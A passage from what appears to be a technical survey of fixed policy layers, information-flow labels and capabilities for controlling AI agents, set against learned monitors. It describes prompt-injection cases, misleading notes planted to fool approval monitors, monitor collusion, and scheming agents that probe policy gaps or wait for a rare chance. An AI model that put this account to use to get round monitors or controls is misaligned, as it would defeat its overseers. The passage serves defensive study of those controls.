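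A certified revision can still be dangerous. In a comparison of eight policies, four revised policies still allowed every legitimate task but also allowed a forbidden sequence. In a larger example, where an agent had to send a report at most once, raising the send quota to two preserved all the old workflows but allowed a second send. For AI control, allowing a forbidden sequence is a more serious error than blocking a legitimate task, and finding it takes a separate search through possible runs. The search took under a second with a limit of six events, but with a limit of eight it visited about 12 million points and took more than two and a half minutes. Exhaustive search therefore suits small workflows better than an open-ended maintenance job.

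### Checking a plan before anything runs

Schneider's limits apply to monitors that use only the execution so far. He excluded tools that analyze a whole program before it runs, because they have information about what the program could do later. An agent can supply such information by committing to a complete plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea to extend CaMeL, a defense against prompt injection in which a language model writes the plan for a task as a short program in restricted Python.

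CaMeLoT parses the program and turns it into a finite-state model. Each state is a point in the plan, and each transition is a step that could follow. The model includes both outcomes of each branch and the choice to repeat or leave each loop, so it stays finite however often a loop might run. The states also record which tools the plan has already called and which arguments come from untrusted sources. Before any tool runs, a model checker tests the policies by exploring every path through the model.

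The policies are formulas in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. One of them, for an agent that handles security alerts, is in slightly shortened form:

AG(create_ticket ⇒ AF(resolve ∨ escalate))

Here A means "on every path", G means "always" and F means "eventually". The formula means that on every path, at every point, if the agent creates a ticket, then on every path from there it eventually resolves the incident or escalates it. A monitor that checks only past actions could not enforce this, because a resolution might always come later. The model checker can check the plan through to its end. If it finds a path on which the ticket stays open, CaMeLoT describes that path to the language model, which rewrites the plan.

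Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven policies for the security-alert agent and an unsafe plan to violate each. CaMeLoT caught all seven violations, while a simplified version of CaMeL's checks caught one. This gap was expected because the researchers had chosen policies that go beyond what CaMeL can express. CaMeLoT also caught the violations in four tests where Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans, including one where the user told the agent to skip an approval.

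Many rules still need a check at run time. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo. The others depended on facts unknown at the planning stage, such as who can read a shared file at run time. The model also includes paths that the real program never takes, so the planning-stage check sometimes rejects a safe plan.

The method fits the maintenance agent poorly if the agent picks each command after seeing the result of the last, because there is then no complete plan to check. Its tests also provide little evidence about scheming, because CaMeLoT, like CaMeL, is a defense against prompt injection, and Nikolaou and colleagues did not test a planner that deliberately tried to get a harmful plan past the model checker.

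### Can fixed permissions follow changing trust?

A more general objection is that permissions stay the same while the agent's trustworthiness changes. *SoK* (Shi, Du et al., 2025), a survey of agent security, calls this a mismatch between trust and authorization. An agent that has just read a hostile web page may be much more dangerous than before, but it keeps the same permissions.

One argument for the objection is a theorem that no procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever violate a given set of permissions. The proof uses an agent that simulates another program and deletes the root directory if and only if that program halts. A procedure that could always predict the deletion would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. But the theorem concerns predictions made before the agent runs. A policy layer can deny the deletion when the agent attempts it,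 without having predicted the attempt.

Shi and colleagues reply, in effect, that checks on the current step miss harmless-looking actions that prepare for a destructive one. That is true, but the destructive action must still pass the check. Their argument is stronger when every step looks harmless and the damage comes from the combination. Rules with memory address this case.

Changing trust is a practical concern even without the theorem, and rules that depend on earlier events partly address it. For example, a rule can revoke the agent's permission to send email after the agent reads a page from outside the company. This reduces the agent's permissions when the risk rises, and the policy layer can check the recorded event that triggers the rule without estimating the agent's state of mind.

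Shi and colleagues propose going further by dividing a score for trust in the agent's beliefs and intentions by a score for the risk of the action. A high ratio would let the action proceed, a middling one would send it to a human, and a low one would block it. Fixed code can do the division, but it needs a trust score as input. If a learned model produces that score by estimating the agent's intentions, the verdict will reflect that model's errors, and a scheming agent has an incentive to appear trustworthy.

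Without such an estimate, the layer cannot detect some differences. In one of their examples, an agent with permission to read email might use it to summarize meeting notes or to find password reset links. The recorded actions could be the same in both cases. If an agent was scheming from the start, there may also be no event that triggers the layer to tighten the agent's permissions.

### One read, no more uploads

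Even when the trigger is easy to record, the resulting restriction can be too broad. At step 4, after reading the inventory, the maintenance agent might add only the line "disk check passed" to the status report and then try to upload the report. The layer would deny the upload, just as it did when the report contained the inventory. In both runs the agent read the inventory, edited a file and proposed an upload, and the automaton has no transition for an upload from that state.

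The owner wanted both local checks and harmless reports. Under this rule, the agent can do both only if it sends every report before it opens the inventory, which is useless if the reports are supposed to describe the checks. Resetting the state at the start of each session would allow uploads again, but the agent could then copy the inventory into a report in one session and upload it in the next. A human could approve each blocked upload, but would have to review every report sent after the agent first reads the inventory. The automaton's single bit records only whether the agent has read the inventory. To allow harmless reports and block those that contain inventory data, the layer would also have to track which files contain that data.

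## Capabilities and data-flow labels

A policy layer can use labels on data to track which files contain material from the inventory and to keep data from reaching the wrong place. Agent designs often combine labels with capabilities, an older idea that ties the permission to use a file or tool to the reference a program uses to name it. Capabilities keep a program from acting on permissions it was never meant to use.

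### Capabilities and access lists

A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and permits its holder to use it. *Early Capability Architectures* traces the word to Dennis and Van Horn of MIT, who introduced it in 1966 in a design for an operating system that runs many programs at once. In their design, the operating system maintains a list of capabilities for each running computation. Each entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and gives the permitted uses, such as reading, writing or executing. A program refers to an object by its entry's position in the list, so it cannot refer to an object that has no entry.

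An access list belongs to the resource instead and records who may use it. When a program asks for a file by name, the system checks whether the program, or the person running it, is on the file's list. In Anderson's table of users against files, an access list is a column and a capability list is a row. The table shows who may do what, but not how a program specifies the file it means or whose permission it uses to open that file. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) reject the view that the two lists are different ways of storing the same information, which they call the "Equivalence Myth", and argue that it obscures the benefits of capabilities.

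### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy describes how that gap destroyed billing records at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare provided a compiler that let customers name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in its home directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the billing file. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite it because the compiler had permission.

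The compiler was the deputy. It held permissions from both the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to specify which set to use. Hardy considers having the compiler refuse all names in that directory, but some customers might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse only the billing file, but would then need updating whenever another sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two sets of permissions, and soon found that some applications needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen logical operators.

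With capabilities, the compiler would hold one token for the statistics file, and the customer would pass it another for the debugging output. A customer without a token for the billing file could not make the compiler write debugging output there, so the compiler would not need to check file names.

An AI agent can be like either the compiler or the customer. Under prompt injection, the agent is the deputy, like the compiler, because it has its owner's permissions and may take a file name or an address from an outsider's text. A scheming agent is more like the customer, and its tools are the deputies. Suppose a reporting tool on the company's server can write to any directory and takes the name of its output file from the agent. A rule on the agent's own file access would not protect the billing records, because the tool does the writing. If the tool accepted only a capability for the output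 file instead of a name, the agent could make it write only to files that the agent itself may write to.

Capabilities don't restrict what the agent does with the access it legitimately has, so the maintenance agent could still upload the inventory inside its report.

### Narrowing and withdrawing access

In Dennis and Van Horn's design, a program could start a second computation and grant it capabilities from its own list. The program could withhold some rights, for example by granting permission to execute a segment without permission to read it, but it could not grant a right it lacked. If every agent system followed this rule, permissions could not grow as one agent delegated work to another. The maintenance agent could give a helper read-only access to the log directory, and the helper could not change the logs or open the inventory, whatever it read or decided.

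*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor that checks such limited tokens outside the model. Across 1,350 sandbox trials, no file outside a token's scope disappeared. In 750 of them, the monitor only had to reject forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records before a model saw them, and it rejected them all. The remaining trials included 83 attempts to delete something out of scope, and a check of the path's text alone would have allowed 34 of these. Leong describes this as a test that deterministic code works correctly, which is little evidence of how it would fare against an attacker who adapts. The tokens gave no protection inside their scope, where a deputy with a valid token caused deletions in 31 of 42 trials.

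Miller and colleagues also call it a myth that capabilities cannot be revoked. Dennis and Van Horn's design already had an instruction that let a program revoke a capability by erasing it from the list of a computation it had started. A policy layer does much the same when it withdraws an agent's tools after the agent reads untrusted text.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves what such a rule achieves for agents that follow a plan made before they read anything untrusted. In one example, an agent looks up Alice's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. The email contains an attacker's instruction to send the number to a website. Alice's task doesn't require the web tool, so the monitor withdraws it when the agent reads the email. The model may still attempt the call, but the monitor denies it.

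Dongol calls this withdrawal a fence and judges it against a reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. An agent is *relatively secure* if it leaks nothing that the reference agent wouldn't also leak. This standard allows disclosures that are part of the task. If Alice wants her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injected instruction that triggers the same message reveals nothing new. But the assistant fails the standard if an injected instruction makes it add a private code to the message, because the reference agent would never send the code.

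The main theorem states that any plan is relatively secure if the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call, does so no later than the first untrusted read, and never gives the tools back. Dongol illustrates the importance of timing with an agent that reads both an untrusted email and a secret:

| Order of steps | What an injected message could still reveal |
|---|---|
| Read email, read secret, withdraw tool | The secret |
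| Read email, withdraw tool, read secret | Private data already in the agent's memory |
| Withdraw tool, read email, read secret | Nothing |

The theorem assumes that each injected instruction leads to a single tool call, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. It also assumes that the model doesn't use secrets or the monitor's replies to decide when to obey, though a scheming model might well do so. The theorem doesn't cover agents that choose each action as they go, like the maintenance agent, because they have no fixed plan.

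A fence can also prevent legitimate work. For example, an agent that loses its email tool after reading an email can't reply to it. Relative security doesn't measure this problem, because the reference agent loses the tool too. Operators therefore have to check separately that the agent can still finish its tasks.

A follow-up paper, Dongol's *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), extends the theorem from leaks to unwanted actions. Its test allows the agent to do only what the reference agent could have done with the same trusted inputs and some possible untrusted text. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the test rejects an injected second payment, since no invoice would make the reference agent pay twice. It accepts an injected change of payee, because an attacker who writes the invoice could have put that name on it. The plan is weak because it relies on the invoice for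 the payee, and restricting the agent to what the reference agent could do doesn't fix that.

Some tasks need the tool after the agent has read untrusted data, so Dongol also considers user approval. If the user approves the next message whatever it contains, an injected call can use that approval to send private data. Approving one exact message limits an injected call to sending that message, but the layer then needs a reliable way to identify the exact value the agent is sending.

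### Value handles

Agenra, the policy language with the revisable quotas, stores values itself so that it can identify them. In the main example from Shivakumar and colleagues, an agent has to send the public part of a confidential report to Alice once. It reads the report, calls the Sanitize tool, which keeps only approved fields, looks up Alice's address in a designated directory, and sends the message. If the agent supplied the message as text, it could paste in the confidential report and call it the public part. The layer would then have to recognize the report from its contents.

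Agenra instead stores the result of each tool call and returns a value handle, a reference to that stored result, which nobody can change afterwards. To send the message, the agent writes Send(body=s, recipient=a), where s and a are handles. The layer retrieves both values from its own store, together with a record of the calls that produced them. It checks the values and passes them to the mail tool. The agent can't submit the confidential report while naming the summary, because the same handle determines what the layer checks and what the tool sends. A handle resembles a capability in this respect, but it doesn't give permission by itself. Agenra checks the permissions separately:

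| Proposed message | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The sanitized summary, to the address from the directory | Allow | It passes every check |
| The full report, to Alice | Deny | The report is confidential |
| The summary again, even if the first attempt failed | Deny | The agent has used its one send |
| Some other public text, to Alice | Deny | Sanitize did not produce it |
| An edited summary, under an approval for the original | Deny | The approval covers one stored value |

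The fourth row depends on a rule about the origin of the message. Without that rule, the agent could send Alice any public text, since the classification alone doesn't identify the right document. Shivakumar and colleagues found that even with the rule, the agent could run Sanitize on an unrelated record that an attacker had written, and the output would pass because it came from Sanitize. They closed this gap by also requiring the input of Sanitize to come from the tool that reads the report. The policy still allowed all six legitimate orders of the steps.

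Handles protect the values only if the agent can't reach the store that holds them. Agenra separates the agent from the store with an ordinary Python feature, which Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge does not isolate arbitrary Python code. If the agent could run its own code in the same process, Agenra would need a stronger barrier.

### Labels on a lattice

Agenra's "public" and "confidential" are labels, marks that record the secrecy or origin of data and follow it through copies and combinations. The theory comes from Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Access controls of the time decided who could open a file but ignored where its contents went next. Denning's model has a set of labels, a relation for permitted flows and an operation for combining labels. In the notation that later systems use:

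- A ⊑ B means that data with label A may flow to a place with label B. B is then at least as strict as A.
- A ⊔ B, the *join* of A and B, is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both.

A value computed from several others takes the join of their labels, and it may flow only to places whose labels are at least as strict as that join.

Denning argues that the properties of these operations follow from what it means for information to flow. If data may flow from A to B and from B to C, a ban on flows from A to C would be pointless, because a program could go through B. The relation must therefore be transitive. Similarly, a program that may store a + b in a variable must also be allowed to store a alone there, since it could get the same result by setting b to zero. So the label of the sum must be at least as strict as the label of each part. If the set of labels is finite and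 includes a least strict label, these properties make it a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a join and a strictest label that may flow to both.

If every step obeys the rule, any sequence of steps does too. A layer that keeps its labels up to date can therefore check actions one at a time, without searching the history for every indirect route by which the inventory could reach the reporting site.

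On a single scale, such as unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret, the join of two labels is the stricter one. Labels can also be sets, as in Denning's example of a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. A file that combines medical and financial data gets the label {medical, financial}, which is stricter than either label alone, and its contents may go only to places whose labels include both.

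A label can have several parts, each with its own order. Sistla and colleagues use one part for secrecy, from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and one for origin, from Trusted to Untrusted. If a program combines the inventory, labeled (Sensitive, Trusted), with a web page, labeled (Public, Untrusted), the result is labeled (Sensitive, Untrusted). Rules can then test secrecy for uploads and origin for edits to important files.

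Denning also distinguishes fixed labels from labels that change with the contents. If the status report had a fixed Public label, the layer would have to stop the agent from copying the inventory into it. With a changeable label, the layer can allow the copy, raise the report's label and stop the upload, so the agent can still use the file for other work on the machine.

### The same upload, with a different verdict

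Tether, the policy engine from Sistla and colleagues, uses changeable labels. It stores a label σ(r) for each file r and one label T, the *context label*, for everything that the agent has read into its working memory. Leaving aside a few details, such as separate labels for a file's size and location, three actions change these labels as follows:

- Reading r changes T to T ⊔ σ(r), because the agent now knows what was in the file.
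- Writing to r changes σ(r) to σ(r) ⊔ T, because the agent may write anything it knows.
- Copying s to d changes σ(d) to σ(s), joined with the label of the directory that holds d. T stays the same, because the data goes from file to file without passing through the model.

A simplified upload rule lets the agent send a file to an outside site only if the file's label, σ, is Public. The inventory starts with the label Sensitive, and everything else is labeled Public.

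| Step | Action | Verdict | Label of the report afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload the report | Allow | Public |
| 2 | Copy the inventory into the report | Allow | Sensitive |
| 3 | Upload the report | Deny | Sensitive |

The agent issues the same command in steps 1 and 3, but the layer blocks it in step 3 because the report's label has changed. Copying the report to temporary files would not avoid the block, since each copy keeps the label. A different report that contains only public data keeps its Public label, so the agent can still upload it after step 2. The one-bit rule from the previous section would have blocked that upload too.

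The improvement disappears if the agent reads the inventory itself. Suppose it displays the file, which raises T to Sensitive, and then adds the line "disk check passed" to the report. The write raises the report's label to Sensitive, so the layer denies the upload even though the line is harmless. Tether's fuller policy also joins T with the label of the file being uploaded before each upload, so once the agent has read the inventory, it can't send even an untouched public file to an outside site. This precaution is reasonable because the agent writes the upload command and could include what it has read.

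Nobody can tell from inspecting the model which parts of its context influenced a given line of output, so one label has to cover the whole context. Tether likewise treats anything an ordinary program writes as possibly containing anything the program has read.

Tether deliberately overestimates data flows. If it records a flow that didn't happen, the layer may block a harmless action. But if it misses a real flow, a file keeps a label that is too low, every later copy inherits the error, and the upload rule approves data it should have stopped. To look for missed flows, Sistla and colleagues generate chains of file operations with known labels, carry out each step through a randomly chosen operating system mechanism, and compare Tether's labels with the correct ones. On their benchmarks, overestimates and other false alarms together affected fewer than 5% of harmless runs.

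### Labels as a query over past events

FORGE, the monitor from Palumbo and colleagues, reaches similar verdicts without storing a label for each file. It records messages, tool calls and tool results as points in a graph and draws an edge from one event to another if the later event may depend on the earlier one. When the agent proposes an action, Datalog rules work out the labels from the graph. Adapted to the inventory, the rules could be:

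```
HasSecret(e) :- InventoryAccess(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
Deny(a)      :- Upload(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". An event carries the secret if it accessed the inventory, or if it depends on an event that carries the secret. The second rule refers to itself, so it covers chains of any length. The layer denies any upload that carries the secret.

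In the three-step example, the first upload comes before the copy, so it doesn't depend on the copy and no rule denies it. The command that copies the inventory satisfies the first rule. Its result depends on the command, the model's next message depends on the result, and the second upload depends on the message. The second rule passes HasSecret along this chain to the second upload, which the third rule denies.

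The graph is coarser than Tether's labels in one way. FORGE assumes that each message from a model depends on everything in the history the model received. After the copy, a single agent in a single conversation could upload nothing, not even reports that never contained the inventory. The graph is more useful when several agents work in parallel. An agent that has received nothing derived from the inventory can keep uploading, even if another agent has just read the inventory. This works only if the graph has all the relevant edges. If one agent left the data in a shared file and FORGE recorded no connection when another picked it up, the rules would treat the second agent as if it had never received the data.

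The main example policy in Palumbo and colleagues' paper also requires a message to depend on untrusted input, not just sensitive data, before denying it. A second pair of recursive rules tracks the untrusted input. This requirement suits prompt injection, where an outsider's text causes the leak, and lets a user send sensitive data externally when no such text is involved. But a scheming agent can leak data without outside prompting, so the operator would have to drop the requirement, as the three rules above do, and accept that the layer will block more legitimate messages.

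Palumbo and colleagues tested the approach with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. The agent could read files with classifications up to top secret and send email. In each of five attack trials, it had to summarize an outside document with planted instructions to send top-secret data to an external address. In five harmless trials, it summarized an internal report for a colleague. The safeguards were:

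| Safeguard | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that told the agent not to leak data | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Clearance rules, with the agent cleared for top secret | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Clearance rules, with the agent cleared only for secret | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| The rule on untrusted input combined with sensitive data | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The clearance rules are a classic military policy that forbids reading above one's clearance or sending to anyone with a lower one. An agent cleared only for secret couldn't open the top-secret file. An agent cleared for top secret could open it, but could email only recipients with the same clearance.

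Five trials are far too few to establish a low attack rate for a probabilistic safeguard. Here the zero attack rate follows from the rules, as long as every email passes through FORGE and FORGE records its dependencies, so more trials of the same kind would add little. The test is more informative about the prompt, which failed every time, although newer models may resist such instructions more often. It also shows that the agent could still complete this simple office task under the rules.

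### CaMeL: two models and an interpreter

Tether and FORGE let the model read untrusted text and then restrict what it can do. CaMeL, the defense from Google DeepMind that CaMeLoT extends, keeps such text away from the model that makes the plan. As Nikolaou and colleagues describe it, CaMeL has three parts:

- The planner, a language model, turns the user's request into a program in restricted Python. It doesn't read untrusted text directly.
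- A second language model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. The program calls it like a function, for example to find an address in a message.
- The interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and it checks the tags against the policy at every tool call.

Separating the planner from the second model protects the sequence of actions but not the data that goes into them. Suppose a user wants to tell Bob about a meeting, and Bob's address is somewhere in a group chat. The planner writes a three-step program that reads the chat, asks the second model for Bob's address and sends the message there. An attacker who posts in the chat can't add a fourth step, because the planner wrote the program without seeing the chat. But the attacker may get the second model to return the wrong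 address, and the program would then send the message to the wrong person.

The tags record where each value came from. The interpreter has tagged the address as coming from the chat, so a policy that requires a trusted source for recipients will block the message, even if the address is correct. When a program combines two values, their tags combine on the same principle as in Denning's lattice. CaMeLoT, for instance, gives the result the least trusted origin among its parts.

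CaMeL calls these tags "capabilities", which is confusing because they work as labels. Each tag describes a value, and the policy uses the description to decide where the value may go. A capability in the usual sense permits its holder to use a resource, which a CaMeL tag does not do. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) accordingly describes CaMeL as a combination of two separated models and information-flow control, the general name for enforcement by labels. It also shows that CaMeL's tags miss some flows through a program's branches.

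CaMeL relies on the planner to write a program that serves the user, so it is designed to protect against outsiders. It also fixes the division between the models in advance. LLMbda, a small programming language for agents by Garby and colleagues, is more flexible. Every value in LLMbda has a label, and the label of a conversation with the model is the join of the labels of all messages sent in it. A program can fork the conversation, show the model sensitive text in the copy, keep the answer and discard the copy. The answer keeps its strict label, but the main conversation's label doesn't rise because that conversation never contained the sensitive text.

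Garby and colleagues proved in Lean that the labels are sound for every LLMbda program, including programs that a model writes during the task. Soundness here means roughly that a program's public results reveal nothing about its secret inputs, except perhaps through whether the program finishes. An agent written in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks in AgentDojo's banking tests. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks turned off. Turning those checks on halves CaMeL's success rate.

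### Releasing a harmless report

Forking would let the maintenance agent learn the result of a disk check without reading the inventory in its main conversation. But the result comes from the inventory, so it is also labeled Sensitive, and the agent still can't put it in a report for the outside site. Joins can only keep a label the same or make it stricter. To send "disk check passed", the system needs an explicit declassification step, which lowers the label.

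Agenra's Sanitize is a declassification step. It labels its output Public because the application's developers vouch for the fields it keeps. As Shivakumar and colleagues point out, changing a label does not remove secret content, so the protection depends on what the tool does. Sistla and colleagues left declassification out of Tether because their benchmark policy didn't need it, but they say others could easily add it.

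For the maintenance agent, the company could write a small program that reads the inventory, runs the check and returns only "passed" or "failed", labelled Public. The agent could run this program but not change it, and would never read the inventory. Reports could then go out after the check, which the one-bit rule did not allow. The program would become part of the trusted base, so someone would have to review it as carefully as the policy.

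FIDES, another defense for agents that uses labels, has an optional exception that releases results with only two possible values, such as yes or no, because they carry so little information. Garby and colleagues object that, on a given run, nobody can tell whether such a value is the intended harmless release or a real leak. They also warn that a program that can extract one bit as often as it likes can eventually recover a whole secret. An agent that can choose what the program checks, such as whether a certain server appears in the inventory, could reconstruct the file from enough answers. The company should therefore fix the question in the program's code and limit how many results the agent can send.

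## Why a fixed check is harder to subvert than a learned monitor

An operator could also ask a language model to enforce these rules. Told never to let inventory data leave the company, the model would read each proposed upload and approve or deny it. It might even handle harmless reports better than fixed code does, because it could see that a report contains only a line about a disk check. The argument for fixed code in AI control is about something else: how hard it is for an agent that wants a forbidden action to get the check to approve it. The argument has four premises:

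- Fixed code has no aims and shares no training with the agent, so it cannot collude.
- It reads facts about an action, not the agent's account of it, so the agent cannot persuade it.
- It gives the same verdict on the same action in the same state, so people can prove how it will behave for every sequence of actions, including one that a scheming agent saves for a rare moment.
- Each of its failures has a cause that people can find and remove.

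### Collusion and shared mistakes

A learned monitor colludes if it knowingly approves harmful actions because it shares the agent's aims. The risk is greatest when the monitor is a copy of the agent or a closely related model, since the training that gave one hidden aims may have given the other the same aims. Fixed code can't collude in this sense because it has no aims to share.

A learned monitor can also be too lenient without any hidden aim. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models judge the risk or correctness of actions from four coding and tool-use datasets. The models missed bad actions more often when an action appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user's message presented the same action in a fresh context. Telling a model that the action was its own did not alone have this effect. Operators can reduce the problem by presenting actions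 in a fresh context, but developers who test a monitor only on fixed examples may never notice it.

Using another developer's model as the monitor doesn't guarantee independence either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, even after allowing for their higher accuracy.

However, shared training may matter less than shared information. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, built twelve monitors from four small open models and three records of a payment: the invoice email, the company's vendor record and the supplier's web portal. Each monitor read one record and approved the payment if the details matched. Under attack, monitors that read the same record tended to fail together (a rank correlation of 0.70), but belonging to the same model family barely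 predicted joint failure (0.01). Every attack that reliably got a fraudulent payment approved came through one of the records and affected only the monitors that read it. A rule engine that compares the payment with a forged vendor record will also approve the fraud, so pairing fixed code with a learned monitor adds little if both read the same false record.

This finding narrows the premise but doesn't refute it, because the experiment measured shared mistakes and not collusion. None of Zanolini's monitors had a reason to help the attacker. A colluding monitor would approve the fraud even if every record were accurate, while fixed code would not. Protecting against shared mistakes requires separate sources of facts that the agent can't reach.

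### Facts and explanations

A learned monitor reads language, so wording can influence its verdict. Most fixed rules respond only to the facts they compare. In an example from *LEANGUARD*, text planted in a tool's output says that a customer has already agreed to a charge. This has no effect because the policy layer counts an approval only if the customer gives it on a trusted screen. Each approval also applies to one exact proposal and can be used only once.

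In customer-service tests of five models, agents without the layer executed at least 33 calls the policy forbids, and agents with it executed none. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the layer reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents in that test had no permission to change anything, and the share of harmless tasks they completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Strict permissions therefore explain at least as much of the DTap result as resistance to persuasion does.

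A fixed check's advantage would shrink if language models could resist persuasion, and the best ones nearly can. Zanolini attached misleading notes to payments, as a compromised agent might. All 38 notes written against one or two model families made the most susceptible small model, Ministral 3, reject at least half of the correct payments they targeted. The frontier models Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon ignored all the notes they were given from an earlier round. Attacks written against Opus never got it to approve a fraudulent payment. One series changed none of 640 verdicts, and another made Opus block 11 of 320 payments.

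The notes also mainly caused the less dangerous error, getting small models to block correct payments but never reliably getting one to approve a fraud. Text planted in the records was more dangerous. One such notice led DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, to approve 22 of 52 frauds, although the three frontier models approved none.

Operators can also hide the agent's explanations from a learned monitor. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a learned monitor called Auto Mode. According to the security company Backslash Security, Auto Mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed call, but not the agent's reasoning, tool outputs or file contents. Zanolini found that hiding the agent's note from the small monitors removed nearly all of the note's effect.

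For strong monitors, these results weaken the premise that a fixed check is harder to subvert, but some of the difference remains. As Zanolini points out, a result of zero covers only the attacks tried, and the search for attacks on Opus cost about $76. A scheming agent that worked under the same monitor for months would have far more chances to find one that works. The rule engine's resistance doesn't depend on how hard anyone has searched for attacks, because it never reads the note.

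Even a strong model's decision can depend on text unrelated to the payment's details. When an invoice email contained a line that looked like a trace of tampering, Opus rejected 30% of correct payments, even though it reported that every field matched. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected none. Opus's caution may be sensible, but a rule that compares four fields would have approved every correct payment.

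Withholding text from a monitor can also make it miss attacks. Sistla and colleagues found that Auto Mode missed attacks inside scripts when the command line did not reveal what the scripts would do. Tether evaluates scripts by their effects, so it does not need to understand the code or have it explained.

A check whose result can't be changed by persuasive text can also help the monitors around it. In one of Zanolini's tests, a single note led ten of the twelve small monitors to block correct payments. The two that still approved them both read the invoice, so no voting rule could solve the problem. If two votes were enough to release a payment, a forged invoice could release a fraudulent one, but requiring more votes would let the note block correct payments. Adding a rule engine that read the vendor record solved this, because it still approved the correct payments and supplied a second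 source.

### Every sequence, including the rare one

A scheming agent might behave well for months and misbehave only when it sees an unusual opportunity. Tests cover a sample of situations that probably doesn't include that opportunity, so a learned monitor's good record on thousands of ordinary actions gives limited assurance that it would catch the harmful one. With fixed code, a proof can cover every possible sequence of actions.

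Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants for Tether's 24-rule policy that hold for sequences of any length. One of them concerns the context label T, which covers everything the agent has read. If T is at most Sensitive at the start, it never becomes Secret, the strictest level. The proof works by induction:

1. At the start, T is at most Sensitive.
2. Only two kinds of action change T: reading a local resource and receiving data from the network. Each joins T with the source's label, σ(r).
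3. The policy denies both kinds of action unless σ(r) is at most Sensitive.
4. The join of two labels that are at most Sensitive is also at most Sensitive.

So no allowed action or sequence of allowed actions can raise T to Secret. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's intentions, patience or skill. Other invariants state that Sensitive data reaches only local hosts and approved services, and that the agent cannot gain administrator rights after seeing sensitive or untrusted data. A language model helps write the proofs, and Lean checks them. If an invariant is false, the model instead looks for a sequence of allowed actions that breaks it.

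Learned monitors offer no comparable guarantee. Auto Mode could give different verdicts on the same recorded run. A learned check also changes when the operator changes the model behind it. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into fixed rules, compared its rules with a language model that read the whole conversation before judging each call. With a locally run model as the judge, agents completed 16% of airline tasks in all five attempts, versus 32% under the fixed rules. This measures task success, not resistance to an adversary, but it suggests that a company could weaken a learned check by switching to a local model to keep its data on site.

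A proof doesn't show that the invariants are the right ones. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a rule-based system for securing agents' tool use, warns that determinism "is not the same as correctness" and recommends testing the rules on scenarios written by other people. It also reports encouraging results from a language model given structured facts, an explicit policy and a fixed answer format. So a carefully constrained learned monitor may apply a policy well, even though nobody can prove that it always will.

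### A boundary the agent can study

Determinism also helps an agent that knows the rules, because the agent can work out in advance exactly which actions will pass. With a learned monitor it can't be certain, and the risk of discovery may deter it. An agent that never proposes a forbidden action also never triggers a denial, so the operators get no warning. Keeping the rules secret would help only for a while, since the agent can learn from each denial. *LEANGUARD*, for example, tells the agent which rules an action broke and adds a hint, so that honest agents can correct their mistakes.

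Security engineers often design for an attacker who knows the rules. Sistla and colleagues assume that the adversary fully knows Tether's policy but cannot alter or bypass it. The proof about T covers every sequence, so memorizing all 24 rules doesn't help an agent break that invariant.

Studying a policy does help an agent if the policy allows something harmful. Sapien's policies did not rule out every attack, and an agent that knew the rules could look for the remaining gaps without risking a denial. Operators can look for these gaps first. As Palumbo and colleagues note, people can analyze Datalog rules before deployment to find contradictions and to check when the layer would block a sensitive action, although the analysis isn't always complete for recursive rules.

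Learned monitors may also be more predictable than they seem. If capable models make similar mistakes, an agent might guess a monitor's blind spots from its own. Still, fixed rules give up some deterrence where it would be most useful, in the cases that the policy wrongly allows.

### What a proof leaves out

Tether's proofs cover the abstract actions that its engine infers from system calls, not the system calls themselves. If the engine misses a copy, the inventory may leave the company even though the theorem is still true. The guarantee also depends on Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime, which are all in Tether's trusted base.

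Several flaws in Lean were found in 2026. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes heavy automated testing of a data-compression program that had been verified in Lean. The verified code had no memory errors in 105 million runs, according to jmason.ie's post of the same title (2026), but the tests found two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was a memory error in the Lean runtime, which every compiled Lean program depends on. Lean's developers fixed it in *Lean 4.29.1* (2026).

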